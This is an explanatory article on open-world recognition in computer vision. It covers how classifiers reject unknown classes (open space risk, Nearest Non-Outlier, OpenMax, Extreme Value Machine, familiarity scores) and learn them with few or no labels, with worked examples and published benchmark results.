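# Open-world recognition: how machines detect unknown classes and learn them with few or no labels

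## From a fixed list of classes to an open world

Open-world recognition is a machine learning problem, studied mostly in computer vision, in which a system keeps encountering classes that its training did not cover. The system has to detect that an object fits none of the classes it has learned, get a label for the object or manage without one, and learn the new class without forgetting the old ones. Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced the problem under this name in *Towards Open World Recognition* and gave it a formal definition that later work has built on.

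Suppose engineers train a household robot on photographs of twenty kinds of objects, such as mugs, plates, scissors and spatulas. If someone leaves a hammer on the kitchen counter, the robot's recognition software can only label it as one of those twenty, perhaps as a spatula because of the long handle. *Knowledge is Never Enough* (Mancini, Karaoguz and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the usual state of robot vision, in which engineers build visual modules on the assumption that every object belongs to one of a limited set of classes, although any robot in a real house will sooner or later encounter an object outside that set.

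A robot built in 2026 would probably recognise this particular hammer, because vision-language models, networks that learn from images together with text, recognise common objects well. But Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoAsk* that a robot with such a model, asked to "put my cup back", may recognise every cup on the table and still have no way to tell which one the speaker means or where it goes. The robot can't learn this from appearance alone, so somebody has to teach it. The problem has therefore partly shifted from recognising common objects to knowing one person's belongings, though the hammer is still the easier example to follow.

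### How a classifier gets from a photograph to a class

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The same mug in a different light gives quite different numbers, so comparing two photographs number by number is of little use. An image classifier therefore first uses a network to turn the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, the feature vector, often a few hundred or a few thousand long. Training adjusts the network so that similar images have feature vectors that are close together. A second, smaller part of the classifier then computes a score for each class, usually by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The robot has twenty scores, z₁ to z₂₀.

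The last step is a function called softmax. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₂₀))

The results are all positive and add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest. Suppose the hammer scores 5 for "spatula" and 0 for everything else. Then "spatula" gets 148.4 / 167.4, or about 0.89. If the hammer scores only 0.5 for "spatula" and 0 for the rest, the probability drops to 0.08, but "spatula" still wins. As the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes, taking the largest value picks a class even when the model is uncertain between two. All the probability goes to known classes, the ones the system has already learned, and none is left for an unknown class, one that exists in the world but that the system has not learned.

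It would help if the probabilities were at least always low for strange objects. Softmax does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Unknowns*, illustrate the point with four classes. The scores 0, 5, 0, 0 and the scores −5, 0, −5, −5 both give the second class a probability of 0.98, although the evidence for it is far weaker in the second list. Their remedy is to add a constant to every exponential before dividing, so that the absolute size of the scores counts again; with a constant of 1 the two probabilities become 0.96 and 0.40. (These values follow from the formulas. The ones printed in the paper contain arithmetic slips.)

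Some classifiers can become more confident as an image gets farther from every known class. Bendale and Boult warn about this in systems that score an image by how close it lies to each class mean, the average feature vector of a class's training images, and then apply softmax. If two class means lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and the score is minus half the squared distance, an image at 1.5 gets a probability of 0.73 for the nearer class. An image at 20, far from both means, gets a probability for the nearer class that differs from 1 only in the seventeenth decimal place.

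Real networks make the same kind of error. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) show a photograph of rocks that a network classified as a baseball, and a fish of a kind not on its list of classes that it classified as a hammerhead shark. They also tried having the network refuse to answer whenever its top probability was low. This helped somewhat, but only a small fraction of unknown inputs had low probabilities. Another approach is to train an extra class called "other" on pictures of miscellaneous things. This works for the kinds of things in those pictures, but nobody can collect examples of everything a robot might encounter.

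### Closed-set, open-set and open-world recognition

Closed-set recognition is classification that assumes every input belongs to a known class. Researchers test closed-set systems on new images of the classes they were trained on, so a system can score very well without any way to handle an object from an unknown class, such as a hammer. Some closed-set classifiers can decline to classify an input. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, distinguish these from open-set systems because the option is meant for doubtful cases among the known classes, such as a blurred picture that might show a mug or a bowl, and the classifier still assumes that one of the known classes is correct.

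In open-set recognition the classifier may also answer "unknown". It still has to tell mugs from plates, but it should reject the hammer. It should reject it again tomorrow and again next year, since the list of known classes never grows. How hard the task is depends partly on how much of the world lies outside the list, and Geng and colleagues measure this with a number they call openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes))

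Openness is 0 if the test contains only the robot's twenty classes, and about 0.42 if it covers a house with a hundred kinds of object, including those twenty.

In open-world recognition, the robot also learns from what it rejects. It keeps the rejected pictures, a person or a program sorts and labels them, and the hammer becomes the twenty-first class. The robot should then recognise hammers, still recognise mugs, and still answer "unknown" to a corkscrew. The process is a repeating cycle of detecting, grouping, labelling and learning. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes this cycle for a self-driving car that meets a deer, which its training did not include. A low confidence score makes the car slow down. The collected pictures later form a new class, which the car learns from a few examples without forgetting how to handle the others.

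Several neighbouring research fields cover parts of this cycle. Out-of-distribution detection covers the detecting step. It decides only whether an input differs from the training data and does not tell a mug from a plate. Category discovery covers the grouping step, and *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) defines it as sorting unlabelled images into classes, some of them new. Class-incremental learning covers the learning step. *OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes it as learning new classes that arrive in sessions, already labelled, with a test on all classes so far after each session. Zero-shot recognition identifies a class without training images, using a description such as "a handle with a heavy metal head across the end". It can help with the learning step when there are no pictures, but somebody has to supply the description.

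Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) lists papers with "open-world" in the title whose methods never add a class, including one from the reviewers' own laboratory.

### The definition of 2015

Bendale and Boult number the classes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and reserve 0 as a temporary label for anything unknown. Kₜ stands for the set of known classes at time t, and x for the feature vector of an image. A solution to open-world recognition is then a tuple, an ordered list of five parts, [F, φ, ν, L, I]:

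- φ(x) is the list of per-class scores f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, one from a separate recognition function for each known class. A score above zero means that the function accepts x as a member of its class.
- ν is the novelty detector. It takes the whole list of scores and returns 0 if the input comes from an unknown class.
- F is the recognition function as a whole. It returns 0 when ν returns 0, and otherwise the number of the class with the highest score.
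- L is the labelling process. It gives a class number to each item in Uₜ, the collection of inputs flagged as unknown, and so produces a labelled set Dₜ.
- I is the incremental learner. From the existing functions and Dₜ it produces one additional recognition function for every new class.

Each recognition function must also limit its open space risk, which roughly means that it must not accept large regions far from any training example. Softmax probabilities over class means break this condition, as the image at position 20 showed.

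At the start, Kₜ holds the numbers 1 to 20. The network turns the hammer photograph into x, and φ(x) returns twenty scores, the highest of which is 0.3, for "spatula". The simplest novelty detector in the paper compares the highest score with a rejection threshold, the minimum for accepting any known class. With a threshold of 0.5, the score is too low, so ν and F both return 0 and the photograph goes into Uₜ. Over the following week, six more hammer pictures join it, along with a picture of a mug in bad light that also scored too low. A person then looks through the collection and gives the mug its existing class number and the hammers the number 21, so the known classes are now 1 to 21. The learner I builds f₂₁ from the seven hammer pictures. In the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm, which Bendale and Boult offer as a first working solution, this means averaging the pictures' feature vectors.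 The next hammer scores, say, 0.8 on f₂₁, and F returns 21.

If the first hammer had scored 0.6 for "spatula", it would have passed the threshold and never entered Uₜ. The definition states what ν has to do but not how to do it well, which proved hard. In their 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues judged the techniques of the time "genuinely insufficient" for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

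Bendale and Boult write that "Ideally, all of these steps should be automated", but they presume that people supply the labels. Such a source of labels is usually called an oracle, and is normally a person who is assumed to answer correctly. In their experiments the labels were perfect in every round, so a recognition error made extra work for the labellers but did no lasting harm to the system. Bendale and Boult expected errors to compound if the system's own results served as labels. Jafarzadeh and colleagues later criticised this line of experiments because the labels covered all unknown items, including ones the detector had missed, which made the measured performance "unrealistically good". In a real kitchen, a system that mistook a hammer for a spatula would never ask a person to label it.

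### Three meanings of "without labels"

Many later researchers try to do without the oracle and describe the result as learning "without labels". This phrase has at least three meanings, and a system can fit one but not the others.

Learning without labels can mean that no person labels the new items. Jafarzadeh and colleagues use it this way and describe a procedure that replaces the human labeller. Rejected images collect in a buffer. Once the buffer holds enough images, an algorithm sorts them into clusters of similar images, discards or postpones clusters that are too small or too scattered, and gives each remaining cluster a number. The number serves as a pseudo-label, a label the system assigns to its own training data, and the incremental learner treats it like a human label. Waiting for enough images helps keep the system from creating a class for every odd picture, such as one of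 a badly lit mug. People still labelled the original twenty classes, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues set aside the case in which there are no human labels even at the start.

"No labels" can also mean that the classes have no names. A person who sorts the rejected photographs into two unnamed piles has fully labelled them, because each photograph now belongs to one of two new classes.

Labels can also come from the web. Mancini and colleagues had a robot query an image search engine for a keyword and download the results as training pictures. Nobody in the house has to supply pictures, but each download is labeled with the keyword, which may be wrong for that picture.

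Names are less essential to recognition than they seem. Han, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's in a Name?* that an ordinary classifier outputs only an index, such as 7. A separate table, which people wrote beforehand, converts that index to a name, such as "spatula". Category discovery likewise outputs cluster numbers. Jafarzadeh and colleagues compare this to babies, who can pick out and learn new objects before anyone tells them the words.

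A robot can therefore do a lot with a class that has no name. It can recognise object 21 when it turns up again, count how many there are, and put each one back in the drawer where it found the last one. It cannot respond to "bring me the hammer", because nothing connects the word "hammer" to the number 21. Once someone supplies the word, the two can be connected by adding one line to the table, with no further training.

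## Rejecting inputs that lie far from every known class

Before the robot can learn what a hammer is, it must recognize that a hammer belongs to none of the classes it knows and reject it. One way to do this is to measure distance, since an input whose feature vector lies far from those of all the training images probably belongs to no known class. The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm is a simple rule of this kind, and several later methods also use distance but set the limits for rejection differently.

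### Open space risk

A classifier takes a risk whenever it assigns a known class to an input far from all its training data. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, called this open space risk. To define it, Bendale and Boult draw a ball of radius r around the feature vector of every training image. Everything outside these balls is open space, O. A much larger ball, S, encloses the training images and the open space around them. For a class y with recognition function f, the risk is

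R(f) = ∫ f(x) dx over O / ∫ f(x) dx over S

In Geng and colleagues' version, f is 1 wherever the system accepts x as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere. The integrals are then volumes, and the risk is the share of the accepted region that lies far from any training example. If the robot accepts everything in a region of area 12 as a mug, and the balls around its mug pictures cover 3 of that, the risk is (12 − 3)/12, or 0.75.

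A system could bring the risk to zero by accepting only its own training images. Open-set recognition therefore minimises R + λE, where R is the risk, E measures the errors on the training data and λ sets how much those errors count. The formula is more of a guide than something anyone computes. Geng and colleagues call it a qualitative description, since nobody has the unknown classes at training time. Bendale and Boult note that the original definition did not specify how to measure distance or in which space.

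Scheirer and colleagues' first solution started from a linear classifier, which divides the space with a flat plane and accepts everything on one side, however far away. They added a second plane parallel to the first, so the classifier accepts only the slab between them. The slab is bounded in one direction but still extends endlessly in all the others.

Bendale and Boult require each score to fall as an input moves away from the training data in any direction, a property known as abating. They prove that a high enough threshold on any sum of such scores, with non-negative weights, keeps the risk at or below any chosen level, including zero. In the proof, a high enough threshold on each score shrinks the region it accepts until none of that region lies in open space, and combining finitely many such regions adds no open space. The result also holds if the system uses the highest score over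 the classes instead of a sum.

A second theorem extends this to feature vectors that have been linearly transformed, including into fewer dimensions. The guarantee is weaker there, because if some risk remains in the reduced space, the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions dropped.

The theorem guarantees that a safe threshold exists, but not that the classifier is still useful at that threshold. Bendale and Boult warn that at the threshold for zero risk there may be "minimal or no generalization ability". The robot would accept a new picture of a mug only if it lay within r of a stored one, and might reject the same mug from a different angle.

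Some classifiers with a reject option also fail to meet the condition. A linear classifier that rejects inputs close to its dividing plane still assigns its highest confidence to inputs far from the plane, even though these may also be far from all the training data.

### From the nearest class mean to the Nearest Non-Outlier

Nearest-class-mean classification stores only the mean of each class and assigns every input to the class whose mean is nearest. Bendale and Boult started from it because adding a class only requires computing another mean. Ordinary distances between feature vectors may not reflect the classes well, so initial training learns a matrix W that stretches some directions and shrinks or drops others. The distance dᵢ from an input to the mean of class i is the Euclidean distance between them after W transforms both.

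Some mean is always the nearest, so this classifier never rejects anything. The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm adds a radius τ and gives each class the score

fᵢ(x) = Z × (1 − dᵢ/τ)

Z is a positive constant, the same for every class, so it doesn't change the order or signs of the scores. Without it, the score is 1 at the class mean, 0 at distance τ and negative beyond that. The nearest mean still has the highest score, so the algorithm classifies the inputs it accepts as before. It labels an input "unknown" when no class scores above zero, so τ determines how strict the system is.

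Suppose two classes have means at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and τ is 2. The table compares the algorithm with a softmax that gives each class a share proportional to exp(−d/2).

| Input | Distances to the two means | Scores 1 − d/τ | Nearest Non-Outlier | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 3 | 0.5 and −0.5 | first class | 0.73 |
| (2, 3) | 3.61 and 3.61 | −0.80 and −0.80 | unknown | 0.50 |
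| (20, 0) | 20 and 16 | −9 and −7 | unknown | 0.88 |

A threshold of 0.6 on the softmax probability would correctly reject (2, 3), which lies midway between the classes. But no threshold can accept (1, 0) and reject (20, 0), because the remote point has the higher probability. Softmax uses only the difference between the two distances, which is 4 everywhere on the line beyond the second mean, so (20, 0) gets the same probability as the mean, (4, 0).

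Suppose a person then labels several rejected pictures as hammers, and their average lies at (2, 3). The algorithm adds this average as a third mean with the same radius, so it now accepts (2, 3) as a hammer. The old means do not move, but some old decisions change. The point (1, 1.6) was assigned to the first class with a score of 0.06, but it scores 0.14 for the new class and now counts as a hammer.

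### The ImageNet experiment of 2015

Bendale and Boult tested the algorithm on the 2010 edition of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They represented each image by how often each of 1,000 "visual words" occurred in it, rather than by features from a deep network. A visual word is a typical pattern of edges in a small patch. They treated 500 classes as known and the other 500 as unknown.

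In one experiment the system learned W and τ from 50 classes and then added 50 at a time, up to 200. In the other it started with 200 classes and added 100 at a time, up to 500. At each stage Bendale and Boult tested it on the classes it had learned so far together with 100, 200 or 500 unknown ones. To choose τ, they split the initial classes into known classes and classes treated as unknown, found the value that best separated the two groups, and averaged it over several splits. Learning W took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200, but adding a class afterwards was almost immediate.

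In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm improved on plain nearest-class-mean classification by almost 74%. This must be a relative gain, because accuracies on this task were low. According to figures collected in *Online Open World Recognition* (De Rosa, Mensink and Caputo, 2016), nearest-class-mean classification with the same features gets only about 19% of images right on 500 classes, even without unknowns. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because a classifier that can't answer "unknown" gets every image from the 500 unknown classes wrong.

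Nearest-class-mean classification with a threshold on its softmax probability is a fairer comparison for the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm, because it can reject inputs. Bendale and Boult tried this in a smaller test with 100 unknown classes. It did about as badly as the version with no threshold, as the worked example would suggest. The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm also kept its advantage when they repeated the experiments on the 2012 edition of ImageNet with different features.

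The best value of τ was about 5,000, though this number is specific to that feature space, and changing it by 20% had little effect on the result. With much smaller values, the system rejected many images that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

### Extreme-value models

A single radius works well for all classes only if they are equally spread out. Mugs vary more than forks, so a radius that suits forks may reject unusual mugs. One remedy is to use the outermost training images of each class to estimate how far that class extends.

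Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these extreme values follow one of three families of curves, whatever the rest of the data looks like. A method can therefore model the edge of a class without modeling the whole class. The methods below use the Weibull family, whose curves have a scale parameter and a shape parameter.

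Bendale and Boult's OpenMax applies this to an ordinary trained network. It treats the list of class scores just before softmax as a point in space. The whole list is useful because scores for related classes rise together. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and large fish, whereas an unrelated picture that scores high for "hammerhead" often does not. For each class, OpenMax averages the score lists of the training images that the network classified correctly, then fits a Weibull curve to the 20 largest distances between those lists and their average.

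For a new image, the curve turns the distance from the class average into a probability that the image is an outlier. OpenMax does this for the ten highest-scoring classes and moves part of each class's score to an extra class, "unknown". That part is the outlier probability times a factor that is 0.9 for the top class, 0.8 for the next and so on. (The formula printed in the paper would take the most from images close to the average, but the surrounding text implies the opposite.) OpenMax then applies softmax to all the classes, including "unknown", and rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low.

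The hammer scored 5 for "spatula" and 0 for the other nineteen classes, so softmax gave "spatula" a probability of 0.89. If the hammer's outlier probability is 0.9, OpenMax moves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the "spatula" score to "unknown". The scores are then 0.95 for "spatula" and 4.05 for "unknown", which give probabilities of 0.03 and 0.73.

Bendale and Boult tested this with AlexNet, then a widely used network, on 80,000 images. The set contained 50,000 images from the network's 1,000 classes, 15,000 from about 360 other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which were artificial patterns generated by an algorithm to get high scores. OpenMax classified 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3%, and 9,847 more than the network without any rejection. Fitting the curves to more than 20 distances made the system better at rejecting unknown inputs but worse at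 recognising known ones.

The Extreme Value Machine does without class averages. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, objected that the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm ignores how the training data are distributed around each mean. Their method starts from individual training images. For each one, it finds the nearest images of other classes, halves the distances to them and fits a Weibull curve to the results. The probability that a new input x′ belongs with training image xᵢ is then

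Ψ = exp(−(‖xᵢ − x′‖ / λᵢ)^κᵢ)

where λᵢ is the scale and κᵢ the shape of the fitted curve. With a scale of 2 and a shape of 4, the probability is 0.94 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.006 at distance 3. A training image with close neighbours from other classes gets a small scale, so the limit is tight where classes meet and looser where there is room. The score of a class is the highest probability among its training images, and the system answers "unknown" if no class reaches a threshold.

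To save memory, the method drops a training image and its curve if another image of the same class covers it with a probability of at least 0.5. When new classes arrive, it fits their curves using the new images and the old ones it has kept. On ImageNet it kept 16,309 of 64,817 images after the first 50 classes and 74,845 of 255,224 after 200.

Rudd and colleagues compared their Extreme Value Machine with the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm on ImageNet, using features from AlexNet, and the Extreme Value Machine was more accurate at every stage. They used a different distance measure for each, because the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm rejected nearly everything with the measure that worked best for the Extreme Value Machine. The Extreme Value Machine's weak point is the number of neighbours to fit, which extreme value theory does not determine and which accounted for nearly all the variation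 in performance. The number chosen by a search was 33,998, about half of the first training set, although half of a data set would not normally count as extreme values.

Later work changed the method. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) proposed two classifiers that also use extreme values but do not rely on how the known classes lie relative to one another. In *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines* (2022), Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues made training 28 times faster, capped the model's size and reported an accuracy gain of about 12%.

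### Thresholds that adapt to new classes

The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm learns W and τ from the initial classes and never changes them. De Rosa and colleagues argue that this contradicts the idea of an open world, because the best values for 50 classes may not be best for 500. In their version, every labelled image slightly shifts its class mean and adjusts W. The score becomes exp(−d/(2θ)), where d is the squared distance to the class mean and θ is a running average of such distances. The rejection threshold is the average score that images have received for their correct class, which restarts whenever a new class arrives.

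Updating W made ordinary classification much more accurate. With 500 classes and no unknowns, nearest-class-mean classification was right 24% of the time when W was continually updated, and 9% of the time when W was learned from only the first 20 classes. With 1,000 classes, the figures were 19% and 6%.

De Rosa and colleagues tested rejection on a stream of images from 100 known and 100 unknown classes. Their updated version of the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm gave known and unknown images nearly the same average score, which made finding a good threshold for rejecting images "almost impossible". Another of their methods gave the two groups clearly different scores by covering each class with many small balls instead of one large one. It adds a ball when a training image falls outside the existing ones and shrinks a ball that makes mistakes. Both methods rely heavily on labels, however,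 since they receive the correct label of each training image right after predicting it.

Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Deep Open World Recognition by Clustering*, changed the features as well as the limits. They trained a deep network with two additional aims, to pull each image towards its own class mean and to make its nearest neighbours come from the same class. They then learned a separate maximum distance for each class from images held out from the network's training. This limit grows when an image of the class falls outside it and shrinks when an image of another class falls inside.

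They compared four ways of setting the limits, all with the same network, on a collection of household objects with 26 known and 25 unknown classes. One rule, taken from DeepNNO, an earlier deep-network version of the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm, adjusts a single threshold during training. The figures for known classes include only images that the network would have classified correctly without a reject option.

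| How the system sets the limits | Known images rejected | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, DeepNNO's rule | 84.4% | 98.8% |
| One limit per class, learned during training | 83.0% | 98.6% |
| One limit for all classes, learned from held-out images | 4.4% | 26.9% |
| One limit per class, learned from held-out images | 27.4% | 65.2% |

DeepNNO's rule rejected almost all images, including those of known classes. Fontanel and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence on the training images. The network places these very close to their class means, so limits based on them are too tight for new images of the same classes. Setting the limits with held-out images corrects for this, and using a separate limit for each class further improves the balance between accepting known objects and rejecting unknown ones. Even so, the best method accepted more than a third of the unknown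 objects and rejected more than a quarter of the known ones it would otherwise have recognised.

### When unknown objects are not far away

Jafarzadeh and colleagues, including Boult, later questioned whether remote inputs are the main problem. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a network that combines a finite number of bounded functions produces feature vectors that all fit inside some box. A classifier that rejects everything outside that box has bounded open space risk, but it never rejects a real image. Many networks also scale every feature vector to length 1, so no two vectors can be more than 2 apart and a point like (20, 0) cannot occur.

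This argument shows that bounded risk is too easy a requirement for deep networks. Distance may still be useful, because most of the box may be far from any training image, and the 2015 theorem guarantees risk as low as one likes, which is a stronger condition than bounded risk. Distance does catch some unknown images. In tests of OpenMax, images from unknown classes often lay far from the average of the class the network assigned them.

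Jafarzadeh and colleagues consider overlap, where unknown objects get feature vectors in the same region as known ones, at least as serious a problem. The experiments largely support this view. Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax was unlikely to reject an unknown class that differed only in detail from a known one, such as another kind of shark. The nearly equal scores in De Rosa and colleagues' stream also suggest overlap. If the first class in the worked example is "spatula" and a hammer has the feature vector (1, 0), the hammer scores 0.5 and the robot accepts it. Reducing τ to 0.9 would reject the hammer, but also every spatula more than 0.9 from the mean. To separate the hammer from those spatulas, the network would have to give them different feature vectors.

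## How well network scores detect unknown classes

Most detectors of unknown classes can be added to any trained classification network without retraining it. They compute one number from the network's output or feature vectors, treat it as a measure of how familiar the image is, and reject the image if the number falls below a threshold. The results range from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, depending largely on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

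### Four familiarity scores

Researchers call the class scores that a network computes just before softmax, z₁, z₂ and so on, logits. Three common familiarity scores use nothing else:

- The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the probabilities pₖ.
- The maximum logit is the largest of the zₖ.
- The energy is log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …), with a natural logarithm. (Many papers add a minus sign, so that familiar images have low energy.)

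Suppose a robot knows only mugs, plates, scissors and spatulas. It photographs a mug from above, where it looks rather like a plate. It then photographs a hammer and a corkscrew, which are unknown to it.

| Photograph | Logits for mug, plate, scissors, spatula | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug from above | 8, 7, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 8 | 8.31 |
| Hammer | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.95 | 4 | 4.05 |
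| Corkscrew | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 4.89 |

The hammer has a higher softmax probability than the mug, so no threshold on that score can accept the mug and reject the hammer. The mug's softmax probability is low only because the logit for "plate" is nearly as high as the logit for "mug". A threshold of 6 on the maximum logit or the energy accepts the mug and rejects both tools.

The maximum logit minus the energy equals the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability. That probability is at least 1 divided by the number of classes, so the energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. With four classes, this limit is 1.39. The corkscrew reaches it because its logits are all equal, so it has a higher energy than the hammer despite its lower maximum logit.

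Other scores measure distance in feature space, as the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm does. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, gives an image with feature vector x the score

s(x) = −min over i of (x − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the mean of class i. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the training images spread around their class means in each direction, so a deviation counts for less where known images already vary a lot. If the variance is 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the two are independent, an image 2 units from the mean along the first axis has a squared distance of 1. An image 2 units away along the second axis has a squared distance of 4. A simpler method stores the feature vectors of the training images and uses the distance to, say, the tenth nearest.

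### Accuracy on known classes

Researchers usually report the quality of a score as its AUROC, the probability that a random known image scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. Another common measure is the share of unknown images that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones.

By 2021 researchers had developed many special networks and training methods for open-set recognition. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether a well-trained ordinary classifier could do as well. On small benchmarks they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC. Among networks of various designs trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within a single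 family of networks it was at least 0.99. Their explanation is that the probabilities from more accurate classifiers tend to match more closely how often the classifiers are right, so a low probability is a more reliable sign that the prediction is wrong, although strictly this argument covers only images of known classes.

They then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and slightly softened labels. This raised the AUROC of its maximum softmax probability, averaged over six benchmarks, from 0.790 to 0.928. Using the maximum logit instead raised the average to 0.946, slightly above the best specialized methods of the time. The maximum logit helped because unknown images tend to have shorter feature vectors and therefore smaller logits, a difference that softmax largely removes. With the same training improvements, one of the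 leading specialized methods did no better on average than the ordinary classifier.

The older benchmarks left it unclear whether a network had detected a new kind of object or only a different style of picture, so Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, with easy and hard sets of unknown classes. For ImageNet, they measured how far each unused class was from the 1,000 known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories, then used 1,000 distant classes as the easy set and 1,000 close ones as the hard set. For birds, they compared species by 312 visible attributes, such as bill shape. With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC was 0.883 on the easy set and 0.793 on the hard set for birds, 0.907 and 0.823 for aircraft, and 0.787 and 0.728 for ImageNet.

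Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006. Openness is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, because it depends only on the number of classes.

More recent networks show a similar gap. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports results for one ImageNet classifier on the hard ImageNet classes and on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

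| Score | AUROC, hard ImageNet classes | AUROC, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.769 | 0.940 |
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.972 |
| Energy | 0.770 | 0.974 |

No score is best for every network and every kind of unknown class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on several kinds of network. With convolutional networks, the older standard design, scores that compare the leading classes worked best for similar unknown classes, and distance-like scores became more competitive for dissimilar ones. The ranking differed for vision transformers, a newer design. They also cite tests of 56 versions of one network in which AUROC rose with accuracy only up to a point, then fell slightly for training recipes that reached higher accuracy by methods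 such as blending images. The 2021 correlation between accuracy and AUROC therefore has exceptions.

### Results with large pretrained networks

Many systems now take their feature vectors from a network such as DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3, which Meta trained on huge collections of unlabelled images. These networks have learned far more distinctions than a classifier needs for its own classes. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a baseline that used only nearest-neighbour distance between DINOv2 features, with ImageNet classes as the known classes and images of nature, scenes and textures as the unknowns. The baseline reached an average AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it also accepted 28% of unknown ones.

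Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested two detectors that use no class labels. The first fits a single mean and covariance matrix to all the known images together. The second trains a small model on the feature vectors and checks whether the local shape of their distribution around a new image is typical. With DINOv3 features, the second detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 when the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, were known and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were unknown. This nearly matched networks further trained with labels. Across nine image tasks, the gap between the two detectors almost disappeared as the pretrained networks improved, which suggests that the quality of the features matters more than the sophistication of the score.

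However, CIFAR-10 consists of common things such as dogs and trucks, and DINOv3's training data very probably included many of them. The presence of supposedly unknown classes in the training data is a form of leakage.

Results are much worse on deliberately difficult images. To find unknown objects in ImageNet's own validation set, where some labels are wrong, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, started from 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators checked each one using image searches and descriptions from a language model. The final set contains 655 images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

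Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on each of eight classifiers. The best combination, DINOv3 with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 64.4% of the unknown images as known at the threshold that accepted 95% of known ones. The weakest network accepted 80.2% even with its best score. The people who first labelled ImageNet had mislabelled these unknown images, so a robot would probably meet easier ones in most kitchens. But the images come from the same source as the known ones, so a detector cannot succeed merely by noticing a different style of photograph.

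### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to the score can solve the problem. A classifier for cats and dogs learns whatever features separate cats from dogs. An aeroplane may have some of those features, so the classifier can label it a dog with high confidence even though it looks nothing like one. Scores based on logits measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known class to choose, and scores based on features measure whether the feature vector is unusual, but neither measures whether the object belongs to an unknown class.

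Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the feature vectors of the two classes largely overlapped. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance (0.5).

Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error any score could remove. For four ImageNet classifiers, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the feature vectors of both known and unknown images. A real detector never has examples of the unknown images, but even the oracle made errors on difficult data. They call this part of the error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot.

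Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the particular unknown images. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them in advance.

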